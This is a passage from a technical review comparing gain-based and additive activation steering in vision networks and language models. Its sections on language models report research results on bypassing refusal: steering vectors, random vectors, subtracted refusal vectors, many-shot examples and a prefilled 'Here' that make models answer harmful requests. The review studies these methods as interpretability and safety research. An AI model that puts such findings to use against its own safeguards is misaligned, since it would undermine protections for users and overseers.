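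The strengths Lindsay tested may have put addition at a disadvantage. β ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 for scaling and from 4 to 24 for adding, with the same ranges at every layer and without the factor μ. In VGG-16, a layer's average activity varies from 240 in the middle of the network to 1 at the last convolutional layer. If activity in the smaller network varies as much, an addition that was small relative to the activity at one layer could have overwhelmed the activity at another, and an additive strength below 4 might have helped at the seventh layer. Lindsay and Miller's later version corrects for this by including μ, and scaling still worked better.

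Scaling can also produce activity that a network would never produce by itself. With β = 3, a map with a tuning value of −0.5 gets a gain of −0.5, which turns an activity of 10 into −5, but a unit that zeroes negative totals never outputs a negative number. At the strength that worked best in later layers, about 0.75, the gain turns negative only if the tuning value is below −1.33, and tuning values averaged 0.38 in absolute value. Neither study measured how far either rule moved the network from its ordinary states.

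### Too much gain, or gain too early

As Lindsay and Miller increased the gain at the last convolutional layer, the classifiers at first found more of the objects with only a few extra false alarms. At higher gain, false alarms rose quickly and accuracy eventually fell.

Suppose a classifier detects a toaster when its evidence exceeds 10. An ordinary photograph of a toaster provides 16, a toaster overlaid with another photograph provides 8, and an overlaid picture without a toaster provides 4. A gain of 1.5 raises the last two values to 12 and 6, so the classifier gets both pictures right. A gain of 3 raises them to 24 and 12, so it wrongly detects a toaster in the picture without one. The experimenter chooses the gain for the target object, regardless of what the picture shows, so it also amplifies the weak response of toaster-preferring maps to other things. Adding too much evidence would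 cause the same mistake.

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 would also have fixed the first error in this example. One of the journal's reviewers took the early rise in correct detections as a sign of greater sensitivity, and Lindsay and Miller replied that a lower threshold alone could produce it. But they also tested changing only the classifier's threshold, which is equivalent to adding a constant to its final evidence. For the same number of correct detections, this gave more false alarms than scaling the last convolutional layer. So scaling did more than move the threshold, although the two changes also acted at different places in the network.

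In another task, the network had to report whether one quarter of the picture contained a grating of a certain orientation. Scaling maps according to their preferred orientation mainly lowered the threshold, while scaling units according to their position did more to increase sensitivity. Scaling by position multiplied activity in the relevant quarter by 1 + β and activity elsewhere by 1 − β. At the maximum strength, β = 1, it doubled the relevant activity and set the rest to zero, including any response to a distracting grating.

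Gain at early layers helped much less. A map can respond more strongly to toasters than to other objects without making the network more likely to report a toaster. An early map for horizontal edges, for instance, may respond strongly to toasters but also feed later maps that detect greenhouses. To measure each map's influence, Lindsay and Miller calculated gradients, which show how the network's answer changes when a map's activity rises slightly. The correlation between tuning values and gradients was about 0.2 in the first layers and rose to about 0.5 in the last. Some maps strongly tuned to a category even had negative gradients for it, so more activity in them made the network less likely to choose it.

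They also applied the gain at one layer and followed its effect through later ones. Boosting early maps that preferred an orientation didn't reliably boost later maps that preferred it, and the intended pattern gradually disappeared. Setting the gains according to the gradients instead worked significantly better in several middle layers. Early gain was therefore weak partly because it scaled the wrong maps. An engineer who picks components of a language model because they react to harmful words could make the same mistake.

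### Gains and biases that a network learned

Lindsay and Miller applied their changes to a network that was already trained, whereas Thorat, Aldegheri and colleagues (2019), in *Modulation of early visual processing alleviates capacity limits in solving multiple tasks*, let a network learn the changes together with its weights. They used small images of handwritten digits and made each new set of objects by scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way. Using 25 scramblings of ten digits gave 250 tasks, such as "is this a 5 under scrambling 10?" The network had one hidden layer of 32 to 128 units between the image and its yes-or-no answer. For each task, it learned a gain for every pixel and hidden unit, and a bias to add to the input of every hidden and output unit.

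When the researchers switched off the learned gains, average accuracy fell by 43.0 points. Switching off the biases cost only 3.9. They then trained new versions of one network, with 32 hidden units and 250 tasks:

| Changes available during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gains and biases | 94.7% |
| Gains only | 94.8% |
| Biases only | 90.9% |

The first comparison exaggerates the difference because the network had learned its weights with the gains present. Removing the gains after training left weights that no longer suited any task, and accuracy dropped nearly to chance. When the network was trained with biases alone, it achieved most of the same benefit. Thorat and colleagues suggest that gains may dominate in joint training because they multiply the responses and so receive larger corrections at each step. A small early advantage could leave the biases contributing little, even if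 they could have done nearly as well alone.

The remaining gap of 3.9 points isn't negligible, since the network with only biases made 75% more errors. But there were 816 adjustable gains per task, one for each of the 784 pixels in an image and each of the 32 hidden units, compared with about 33 biases. We can't tell from this experiment whether the gains did better because they multiply signals or because there were about 25 times as many of them.

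The task also suited pixel gains. In another test on 500 tasks, a network with both kinds of change was right 94.3% of the time when it had to distinguish a digit from the same digit under other scramblings, but only 60.9% when it had to distinguish different digits under the same scrambling. It had mostly learned to recognize the scrambling. Each scrambling probably puts ink on a characteristic set of pixels, and a gain on each pixel can pick out that set directly, which a bias on 32 hidden units can't do.

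In this network, changing only the first step of processing gave the same accuracy as changing both steps, whereas changing gain early had only a weak effect in VGG-16. Thorat and colleagues trained their gains to suit the next layer, while Lindsay and Miller based their simplest gains on what each feature map responded to most strongly.

### Fluctuating gain and skip connections

Lindsay and Miller's finding that early gain fades led other researchers to try a different kind of gain. *Task Adaptation by Biologically Inspired Stochastic Comodulation* (Boeshertz, Haimerl and Savin, 2023) compared fixed gains with randomly fluctuating ones. In both cases, a small additional network chose which feature maps to scale for each task. In the fluctuating version, the researchers passed the same image through the network several times and multiplied the chosen maps by a new random number each time.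 Neurons near the output whose activity rose and fell with that number were probably receiving information relevant to the task, so the method gave them a higher gain. To measure final performance, the researchers removed the fluctuations and kept only these late gains.

In another test, the pretrained network had to detect 40 attributes, such as glasses or a smile, in photographs of faces. Fixed gain hardly changed the network's late activity patterns, while the fluctuating method changed them considerably. The fluctuating method also raised the F-score on the test images from 66.9 to 68.9. This score combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. Part of the improvement looks like the effect of a lower threshold for answering "yes", since the share of true cases found rose from 62.8% to 73.4% but the share of "yes" answers that were correct fell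 from 74.7% to 66.4%.

A second experiment avoids this problem, because the network had to give each image exactly one of 100 labels and couldn't gain by answering "yes" more often. The researchers also tested a version with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer and add it to the output:

| Accuracy | Without skip connections | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| Only the output weights retrained | 54.5% | 62.8% |
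| Fixed gain | 68.9% | 67.4% |
| Fluctuating gain | 69.6% | 70.7% |

Fixed gain added 14.4 points without skip connections but only 4.6 with them. Boeshertz and colleagues suggest that unscaled information reached the later layer through the skip connections and diluted the effect. This matters for language models because the residual stream is a long chain of skip connections. However, the network with skip connections also started with higher accuracy, so it had less room to improve. The experiment did not test an added signal, which might have been diluted in the same way. The fluctuating method also applied its final gains closer to the output, which may explain some of its advantage.

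Most newer vision models build in multiplication without testing it against addition. *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention* (2025) multiplies the output of a convolutional layer by learned gates, and *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (2026) reports that gating speeds up learning and improves object recognition. *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* compares gain with changes in the position, size or tuning of receptive fields, rather than with addition. The most direct evidence on scaling versus adding in these networks still comes from Lindsay's two studies and the retrained networks of Thorat and colleagues.

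### What carries over to language models

The vision results probably apply best to individual neurons and attention heads. In a convolutional network, a unit's activity is never negative, and zero roughly means that its filter detected nothing. A gain therefore strengthens activity where the filter detected something and leaves zeros unchanged. Marshall and colleagues argue that a direction in the residual stream has no such natural zero. Scaling a head avoids part of this problem, but only if the head writes little when the feature is absent.

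The tasks were also much narrower than what people ask of a language model. In Lindsay and Miller's main experiments, the network had to detect one object that the experimenter had named in advance. A user's request may involve dozens of features, and nobody tells the model beforehand which one matters. Lindsay and Miller also didn't test whether a network looking for toasters could still recognize artichokes. The equivalent test for a language model would check whether it can still do arithmetic when its refusal signal is strengthened.

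Training may matter more than the choice between scaling and adding. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, a review, notes that training can find the changes in activity that a network needs for a well-defined task, which makes lessons from the brain less relevant. Thorat and colleagues' networks fit this view, since biases alone reached 90.9% once the rest of the network could adapt to them. An engineer who steers a finished language model usually can't rely on such adaptation, so the situation is closer to Lindsay and Miller's experiment, where scaling had the advantage. But that experiment used VGG-16, which has neither skip connections nor the normalization layers that alter the effect of a gain in a transformer.

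## Language models steered by scaling and by adding

GPT-2 has the skip connections and normalization layers that VGG-16 lacks. In 2024, Stoehr and colleagues used it to compare scaling and adding under unusually equal conditions. They learned multipliers for scaling and vectors for adding, at the same places in the network and with the same goals. This early result covers only two artificial tasks and small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters.

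### One prompt, two methods

One of the tasks uses prompts that contain a false statement. For example, a prompt asserts that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can answer London, as the prompt suggests, or Warsaw, as it learned in training. Stoehr and colleagues wanted one control, β, that makes Warsaw win at β = 1 and London win at β = −1. For each place, meaning one component's output in one layer at one token, they learned either a number α or a vector v:

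scaling: h' = (1 + βα)h

adding: h' = h + βv

Suppose training sets α to −0.4 for an MLP's output at the word "London". The gain there is 0.6 when β = 1, which weakens the false answer, and 1.4 when β = −1, which strengthens it.

The researchers trained and judged both methods by three standards. One of them, effectiveness, measures whether the intended answer wins in both directions, and its best possible score is 0. When β = 1, Warsaw should win, so logits of 13 for Warsaw and 11 for London incur no penalty. When β = −1, London should win, so if Warsaw gets 12 and London 11.5, London trails by 0.5 and the effectiveness is −0.5.

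Faithfulness measures how little the steering changes the probabilities of all possible next words. The aim was to change only the probabilities of the two answers, but the measure, KL divergence, counts those changes too. Suppose the unsteered model gives London 60%, Warsaw 30% and all other words 10%. Swapping the first two and leaving the rest untouched still produces a divergence of 0.21, where 0 means no change. Effective steering therefore nearly always reduces faithfulness.

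Minimality depends on how many of the learned numbers differ from zero by at least 0.01, and fewer is better.

Stoehr and colleagues fitted many versions of each method to GPT-2 Small, giving the three goals different weights. They then looked for the best trade-offs, meaning versions that no other version could beat on one goal without doing worse on another. Among the best trade-offs between effectiveness and faithfulness, about half used scaling and half used adding. Between effectiveness and minimality, about 85% used scaling.

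The 85% figure partly reflects how the researchers counted changes. In an example with GPT-2 XL, they changed the residual stream after each of 48 layers at each of 19 tokens, a total of 912 places. Scaling needs one number per place, or 912 numbers, while adding needs 1,600 per place, or 1,459,200. A vector added at one place can therefore count as 1,600 changes, and the gap might have been narrower if the researchers had counted places instead.

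### What the number of parameters explains

The vectors generally fitted the training prompts better but lost more of their effectiveness on test prompts. Stoehr and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a method with so many adjustable numbers can fit peculiarities of the training prompts. But one set of their own results complicates the explanation. For GPT-2 Small on the capital-city task, they measured how far the intended answer fell short on average, added up over both directions (lower is better):

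| | Training prompts | Test prompts | Test prompts with different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scalars | 0.99 | 1.57 | 2.66 |
| Fixed vectors | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.16 |
| Scalars that depend on the input | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.10 |

On test prompts with the same wording, the vectors' shortfall grew by 0.06 and the fixed scalars' by 0.58. The vectors lost more only when the wording changed, and even then they stayed ahead. These figures come from one set of training settings and don't measure how much each method disturbed other words, so the vectors may have done better simply because they steered more strongly. Still, having 768 times as many parameters per place didn't make the vectors worse on new prompts.

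In the last row, the gain depends on the activation. The researchers learned a vector for each component and set α to the dot product of that vector with the activation, after rescaling the activation to length 1. An activation that points along the learned vector gets a larger gain. This closed most of the gap to the added vectors, so multiplication itself doesn't explain why the fixed scalars did worse. But the new rule also has more parameters. In GPT-2 XL, one such vector per layer would take 76,800 numbers, far more than 912. We can't tell whether the extra parameters or the dependence on the input caused the improvement.

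Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, compared scaling and adding with equal numbers of parameters. They adapted Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to tasks such as commonsense questions and summarization, with 200 training examples per task. If z is an attention head's output, their rule is

z' = (1 + m) ⊙ z + a

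where every entry of z has its own factor in m and its own offset in a. When they tested the two operations separately, the offsets consistently improved performance more.

Lai and colleagues suggest that scaling changes activations uniformly and may distort them, but their formula gives each entry its own factor, so the change isn't uniform. The difference between the tasks may be a better explanation. In the capital-city prompts, the model already represents both answers, and scaling can strengthen one over the other. Adapting a model to a new task may require a head to produce something it doesn't yet produce, which scaling its existing output can't do.

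For each head, their final method learns whether to scale, add, do both or do neither. It worked better than a version that switched both operations on or off together, which suggests that different heads benefit from different operations.

### Scaling attention to an instruction

An engineer can also scale how much attention a model gives to chosen words. Suppose a prompt consists of an instruction to sound sad followed by a question, and the instruction gets 10% of the attention. Multiplying the attention weights of the instruction's tokens by 5 at every head, then rescaling all the weights to sum to 1, raises the instruction's share to 0.5/1.4, or 36%, and lowers the question's from 90% to 64%.

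*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* tests this method on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. It compares the method with steering vectors computed in several ways, tuning the layer and strength for each. The table shows average success rates by type of task. "Best vector" is the designed vector that did best on that type, which gives addition a slight advantage.

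| Type of task | Instruction alone | Best vector | Instruction with boosted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking on a persona | 86.0% | 58.5% | 92.5% |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3% | 52.7% | 88.0% |
| Answering questions | 62.5% | 59.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% |
| Bypassing refusal | 0.0% | 66.2% | 59.4% |

Boosted attention and the instruction alone both beat the best vector on four of the five types, so much of boosted attention's advantage comes from having an instruction in the prompt. Boosting attention added 19 points for emotions and 6.5 for personas, but nothing for question answering or toxicity.

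It made the largest difference in bypassing refusal, where the instruction alone never worked. But on those tasks a random vector succeeded 82.5% of the time, more often than any other method. A random vector contains no information about refusal, so bypassing refusal may only require disturbing the model enough.

The experiment also included two older methods that multiply attention weights. One reduces the weights of all tokens outside the instruction in selected heads. The other, SpotLight, gives the instruction at least a minimum share of attention in every head. The first bypassed refusal 0% of the time and SpotLight 2.5%. All three methods multiply attention weights, so the large difference in their success rates must come from where and how strongly they do it.

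Too much attention to the instruction can keep the model from answering the question. With SpotLight at a high setting, a model asked how it defines art described only its own sadness. Some additive methods instead produced repetitive, incoherent text at high strengths.

### Scaling neurons

Other researchers scale individual MLP neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons associated with hallucination, or stating falsehoods as facts. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. They measured each neuron's contribution by dividing the length of the vector it writes by the length of the MLP's whole output, then averaging over the words of the answer. For example, if a neuron writes a vector of length 0.2 and the whole output has length 10, its contribution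 is 0.02.

They then trained a simple classifier on these contributions to recognize false answers, with a penalty that pushed the classifier's weights for most neurons to zero. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons ended up with a positive weight, and Gao and colleagues call these H-neurons.

Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations in six models by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant, meaning more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), give up a correct answer when challenged and follow harmful instructions. But in the smallest model, the tendency to give in to a challenge first rose with the factor and then fell. The researchers conclude that simply scaling these activations isn't enough for effective control.

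Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the scaling in three models but measured factual errors instead of compliance. Silencing the neurons changed the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activity changed it by less than 0.1. Both changes could be due to chance. The neurons still predicted errors fairly well within the subject used to identify them. As with the early feature maps in VGG-16, a component's activity can predict a behavior well without having much influence on it. These results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance rather than factual accuracy.

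Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, avoid this problem by choosing gains according to each neuron's estimated influence. They first collect responses that show the desired behavior and mark the important words, such as "unethical" in a refusal. For neuron j, they calculate

gain = 1 + c × b / (F + λ)

Here b is how much a slight increase in the neuron's gain raises the log-probability of the marked words, and F is how sensitive the model's output on general text is to the same change. λ is a constant that keeps the denominator above zero, and c sets the overall strength. Suppose one neuron has b = 2 and F + λ = 4, while another has b = 1 and F + λ = 1. With c = 0.2, their gains are 1.1 and 1.2. The second neuron has half the influence on the marked words but gets the larger change, because changing it affects the model's output on other text much less.

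Wu and colleagues limit how far any gain can move from 1 and then multiply the gains into the model's weights. They compared the method with contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference-of-means vector. Scaling controlled safety, toxicity and hallucination at least as well and reduced the model's general ability less.

This recent result favors a multiplicative method, but it doesn't test multiplication alone. The scaling method explicitly limits its effect on general text, whereas a difference of means does not. The scaling method also sets a gain for every MLP neuron, or about 459,000 gains in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers of 14,336 neurons), while a steering vector at one layer has 4,096 entries. The same formula could produce an offset for each neuron instead of a gain, and comparing the two would be a much better test.

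### Scaling features

A single neuron may contribute to several unrelated behaviors, so some researchers scale features instead. They train an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction is a feature, and some correspond to recognizable concepts. To steer, an engineer

1. runs the encoder to get the strength of every feature,
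2. multiplies the strengths of the chosen features,
3. runs the decoder to turn the strengths back into an activation, and
4. puts the result into the model.

*Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about pictures. A picture of sheep mainly activated sheep features but also activated a dog feature, and the model then answered a question about a dog incorrectly. If the strengths were 8 for sheep and 2 for dog, multiplying the dog feature by 0 would leave 8 and 0. The paper's own method amplifies the features specific to an image, which it finds by comparing the image with a noisy copy. Adding a constant to the sheep feature would instead increase its strength for every picture, including those without sheep. This is equivalent to adding a steering vector along that feature's direction.

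The fourth step can affect a comparison with ordinary steering vectors. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), which works on a speech-recognition model, replaces the original activation with the decoder's output. The decoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, so the replacement changes the model's computation even if every gain is 1. An engineer can avoid this error by decoding the strengths before and after scaling and adding only the difference between the two results to the original activation.

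### How an added refusal vector takes effect

A steering vector comes from outside the model, but it can change the output only through components the model already has. *What Drives Representation Steering?* traces how refusal vectors do this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The researchers estimated how much each connection between components contributes to the difference between steered and unsteered outputs. They then kept the steered signals in the most important connections and reset the rest to their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the vector's effect on the next word.

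In Gemma and Llama, vectors computed in three different ways pointed in rather different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means the same direction), but their sets of important connections overlapped by about 90% or more. The route thus depends more on the model than on the exact vector, at least when the vectors enter at the same layer.

An attention head determines how much attention each token gets and also what information to copy from it. To separate the two, the researchers ran the model without steering, recorded its attention weights, and then ran it with steering while holding the weights at their recorded values. They used similar tests for other routes:

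| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights | 8.8% |
| All changes in the information that heads copy | 64.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on the information that heads copy | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2% |

The refusal vector therefore works mostly by changing what heads copy, and hardly at all by changing where they look. The copying step is linear apart from normalization. If s is the steering vector, h the original stream, V the matrix that determines what the head copies and r the root mean square of h + s, the head copies

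V(h + s) / r = Vh / r + Vs / r

from each token. (The normalization layer's learned factors are left out here.) The direction of Vs is the same for every prompt. In one Gemma head, it corresponds to words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". So in its direct effect on a head, the vector is still an addition, and it doesn't amplify a refusal signal that the prompt has already produced. It may act differently in MLPs, whose neurons are nonlinear, but the study doesn't examine them in detail. It also covers only refusal and one layer per model.

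Boosting attention changes the attention weights, which the refusal vector barely uses. The two methods therefore differ in which parts of the model they work through, as well as in whether they scale or add signals.

### Four differences in one comparison

A comparison of scaling and adding can mix up the effect of the arithmetic with the effects of where the change is made, how many parameters it uses and how it depends on the input. Research shows that each of the last three can matter even when the arithmetic stays the same.

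How much location matters depends on how well researchers choose the change. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes trying to make a model more truthful by editing 16 attention heads. Heads selected for their link to truthfulness gave very different results from random heads when a simple rule determined the edits, but random heads often worked just as well when the edits were optimized. A crude gain at a good location could therefore work less well than an optimized vector at a poor one, or the other way round.

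More parameters can also help. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) reports that in models that handle both images and text, learning a separate gain for each selected neuron worked better than using one gain for all of them. But the number of entries in a vector can be a poor guide to how complex a change is. *What Drives Representation Steering?* reports that setting all but 9 of the 3,072 entries of a Llama refusal vector to zero reduced its success at bypassing refusal on one test by only about 5%.

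In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) kept the directions of their steering vectors fixed but trained gates to adjust the strengths to the model's current state, which depends on the input. This worked better than constant strengths across many languages, behaviors and models.

Stoehr and colleagues held the location constant, and Lai and colleagues also matched the number of parameters. Even with these controls, a fixed gain changes the signal by an amount that depends on the input, while a fixed vector adds the same amount every time. Researchers could measure how much this difference matters by matching the average change. Suppose a head's refusal signal is 2 on harmless prompts and 6 on harmful ones, and both kinds are equally common. A gain of 1.5 adds 1 and 3, for an average of 2, so the control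 adds 2 to every prompt. The gain produces signals of 3 and 9, and the control produces 4 and 8. If the gain then separates harmful from harmless prompts better, the advantage comes from varying the change with the input. An added vector whose strength is always half the head's current signal would have the same advantage.

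## Damage to capabilities and departure from normal activations

Scaling a refusal signal and adding a vector can change the signal by the same average amount but disturb the rest of the network by different amounts. Either method may weaken the network's other abilities or push its activations into states that ordinary inputs don't produce. Some researchers attribute the loss of abilities to these unusual states, but few have measured both.

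### States that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that additive steering almost surely puts a model in a state that no prompt would produce without steering.

The proof starts by counting prompts. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so all prompts can be listed in order of length, which makes the set of prompts countable. At a given layer and position, each prompt produces one activation, so the natural activations are countable too. The activation space is continuous and has uncountably many points, so almost all of them match no prompt.

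Steering might still move one prompt's activation exactly onto another's. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's natural activation as a function of the model's weights. In common transformer designs, this function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. The result also covers difference-of-means vectors, which depend on the weights. An engineer could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the two states would almost surely differ at the next.

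The paper doesn't consider scaling, but its counting argument seems to apply there too. For any two prompts, at most one gain on a given signal moves the first prompt's activation exactly onto the second's, just as at most one steering strength does. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so a gain picked at random from a continuous range will almost surely not produce a match. The exception is a prompt where the signal is exactly zero, because scaling doesn't change its activation. If this is right, the theorem gives no reason to prefer scaling to adding.

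Both arguments also treat activations as exact numbers, but computers round them. A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 2^67,000 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of these prompts must produce the same vector. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a steered activation could equal the activation from some prompt, though nobody could find such a match by searching.

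More importantly, a steered activation that doesn't exactly match any natural activation could be close to one or far from all of them. If natural activations lay at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, adding either 0.001 or 500.5 to any of them would produce a value that matches none, but only adding 500.5 would produce an unusual state.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They subtracted a refusal vector on ten harmful requests and added a vector for an "evil" persona on ten other questions. Their search algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the recorded activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered every prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. This failure is unsurprising, because the first position has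 only as many natural activations as the vocabulary has tokens, so almost any sizable shift would miss them all.

They then made the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position. This usually recovered the original prompt, even when the steering was strong. The steered activations were far from those of every candidate token, but closest to those of the original token. When the researchers ran the recovered prompts without steering, the models gave their ordinary answers.

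Longer prompts didn't reproduce the steered activations either. The researchers put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers in front of a new request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than without any examples. A prompt can therefore produce similar behavior through a different internal state. Making the same model begin its answer with the word "Here" raised the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 16% to 96% on 572 harmful requests, close to the 98% that steering achieved.

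### Stronger steering and declining validity

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer an account in which distance does matter. They tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on pairs of answers to the same request, such as a favorable and an unfavorable restaurant review. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

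Preference measures how much more probable the favorable answer is than the unfavorable one. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still write a sensible answer of either kind. If the favorable and unfavorable answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, preference is 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.006 and 0.0002, preference rises to 3.40 and utility falls to −5.08. But utility counts only the two prepared answers, so it would also fall if the model switched to an equally good review in different words.

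In their experiments, preference at first rose roughly in a straight line with the steering strength m, then flattened out. Utility was highest near m = 0 and declined in both directions. To explain this, Xu and colleagues suppose that ordinary activations lie on or near a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all activations. The rest of the network handles an activation less reliably the further it is from this surface. They represent this reliability, or validity, as

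D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the surface, and L and p control how quickly validity falls. Preference is then (αm + β)D(m) + b, where αm is the direct push from the steering vector. Utility has no direct push and follows β′D(m) + b′. A made-up case with m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, α = 1, β′ = 5 and the other constants at zero gives:

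| Steering strength m | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Up to a strength of 2, the engineer trades utility for preference. Beyond that, stronger steering reduces both.

The curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings and 83% in the worst one. However, the fits don't include any measured distance from the manifold. Xu and colleagues assume that the manifold exists, that validity falls with distance from it and that stronger steering increases this distance. They choose m₀, L and p to match the models' outputs, separately for positive and negative steering. The preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, so it could fit many smooth rises and declines. Utility might fall for another reason, for instance because a large added vector makes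 every other signal relatively small after normalization.

The curves also had similar shapes when the researchers replaced the steering vector with weight changes, whose effect depends on the input. The decline is therefore not limited to adding the same vector every time. However, none of these weight changes purely scaled existing signals.

### Measuring the distance

Testing this account directly requires measuring how unusual an activation is, rather than how far steering has moved it. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the average. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 is half a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second. The paper assumes that activations at equal Mahalanobis distance are equally common, which may not be true if activations lie on a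 curved manifold.

A gain adds nothing new, but whether it keeps activations closer to their average than an addition does depends on the direction and on whether the gain is above or below 1. Suppose activations along some direction average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A gain of 1.5 changes each activation by half its value, a typical (root-mean-square) change of 1, so adding 1 to every activation is an equally large intervention. The gain increases the typical distance from the original average from 2 to 3, while the addition increases it only to √(2² + 1²) = 2.24, because the gain moves the activations that were already extreme the furthest. A gain of 0.5 also causes a typical change of 1 but reduces the typical distance to 1.

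Addition is riskier in directions where activations hardly vary. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a gain of 1.5 typically changes an activation by 0.05, whereas adding 1 moves every activation by ten standard deviations. Amplifying a signal that varies naturally avoids this danger, but so does adding a small vector along the same direction.

If the manifold curves, even distances measured in standard deviations can mislead. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) includes a network that represents positions along a line as points on a curve that folds back on itself, so activations for very different positions can lie close together. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with the corresponding distances in the network's behavior, compared with only 0.06 for straight-line distances. Added vectors and gains on a fixed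 component both move activations in a straight line as their strength increases, so either could move them off the curve.

Another option is to judge the outputs. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses a score called naturalness energy, which adds up how far the model's outputs are from plausible ones as steering moves from its starting point to its target. A low score shows that the outputs stayed plausible, though the activations that produced them could still be unusual.

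No published study appears to have compared how far scaling and adding move activations from their ordinary range when both have the same effect on behavior. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) comes close by comparing steering vectors with control vectors that disturb the model equally. One set of controls has the same length as the steering vector, and another changes the model's outputs on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Steering vectors raised the target behavior by 0.124 on the paper's scale, while the average for all types of controls was near zero, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the increase. But all the vectors were additive, and matching changes in outputs doesn't measure how unusual the activations are.

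### Direction and length

Normalization removes an activation's length before the next component processes it, so perhaps steering should change only the activation's direction. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this idea on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each dataset they computed a difference-of-means direction, then used it to steer the residual stream three quarters of the way through the model.

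They first trained simple classifiers to recognize the concepts from activations. For sentiment in short movie-review excerpts, a classifier for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 92.5% of the time when given the full activation, 92.4% when given only its direction and 53.4% when given only its length. Across all models and datasets, classifiers given only length were right 45% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The activations therefore encode these concepts mainly in their direction.

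That doesn't make length irrelevant to steering. To separate the two, the researchers described the strength of steering by γ, the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the concept direction. A γ of 0 means that the two are perpendicular, and 1 means that they point the same way. Suppose the concept is the second number of the activation (4, 3), which has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6. Three methods can bring the cosine to 0.8:

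| Method | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with a strength chosen for this token | (4, 5.33) | 6.67 |
| Rotation that keeps the length | (3, 4) | 5 |
| The same rotation, then a gain of 1.2 on everything | (3.6, 4.8) | 6 |

In the experiments, these methods reached the same target for every token. The other three methods were ordinary addition, ordinary addition with the original length restored afterwards, and rotation by a fixed angle. Each used one setting for all tokens, so it matched the target only on average.

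At low strengths, tailored addition and length-preserving rotation did about equally well. At high strengths, rotation damaged the models much more, with higher perplexity and lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Aparin and Gaintseva then varied the gain after rotation. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's:

| Target cosine γ | Gain of 0.9 | No gain | Gain of 1.2 |
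|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

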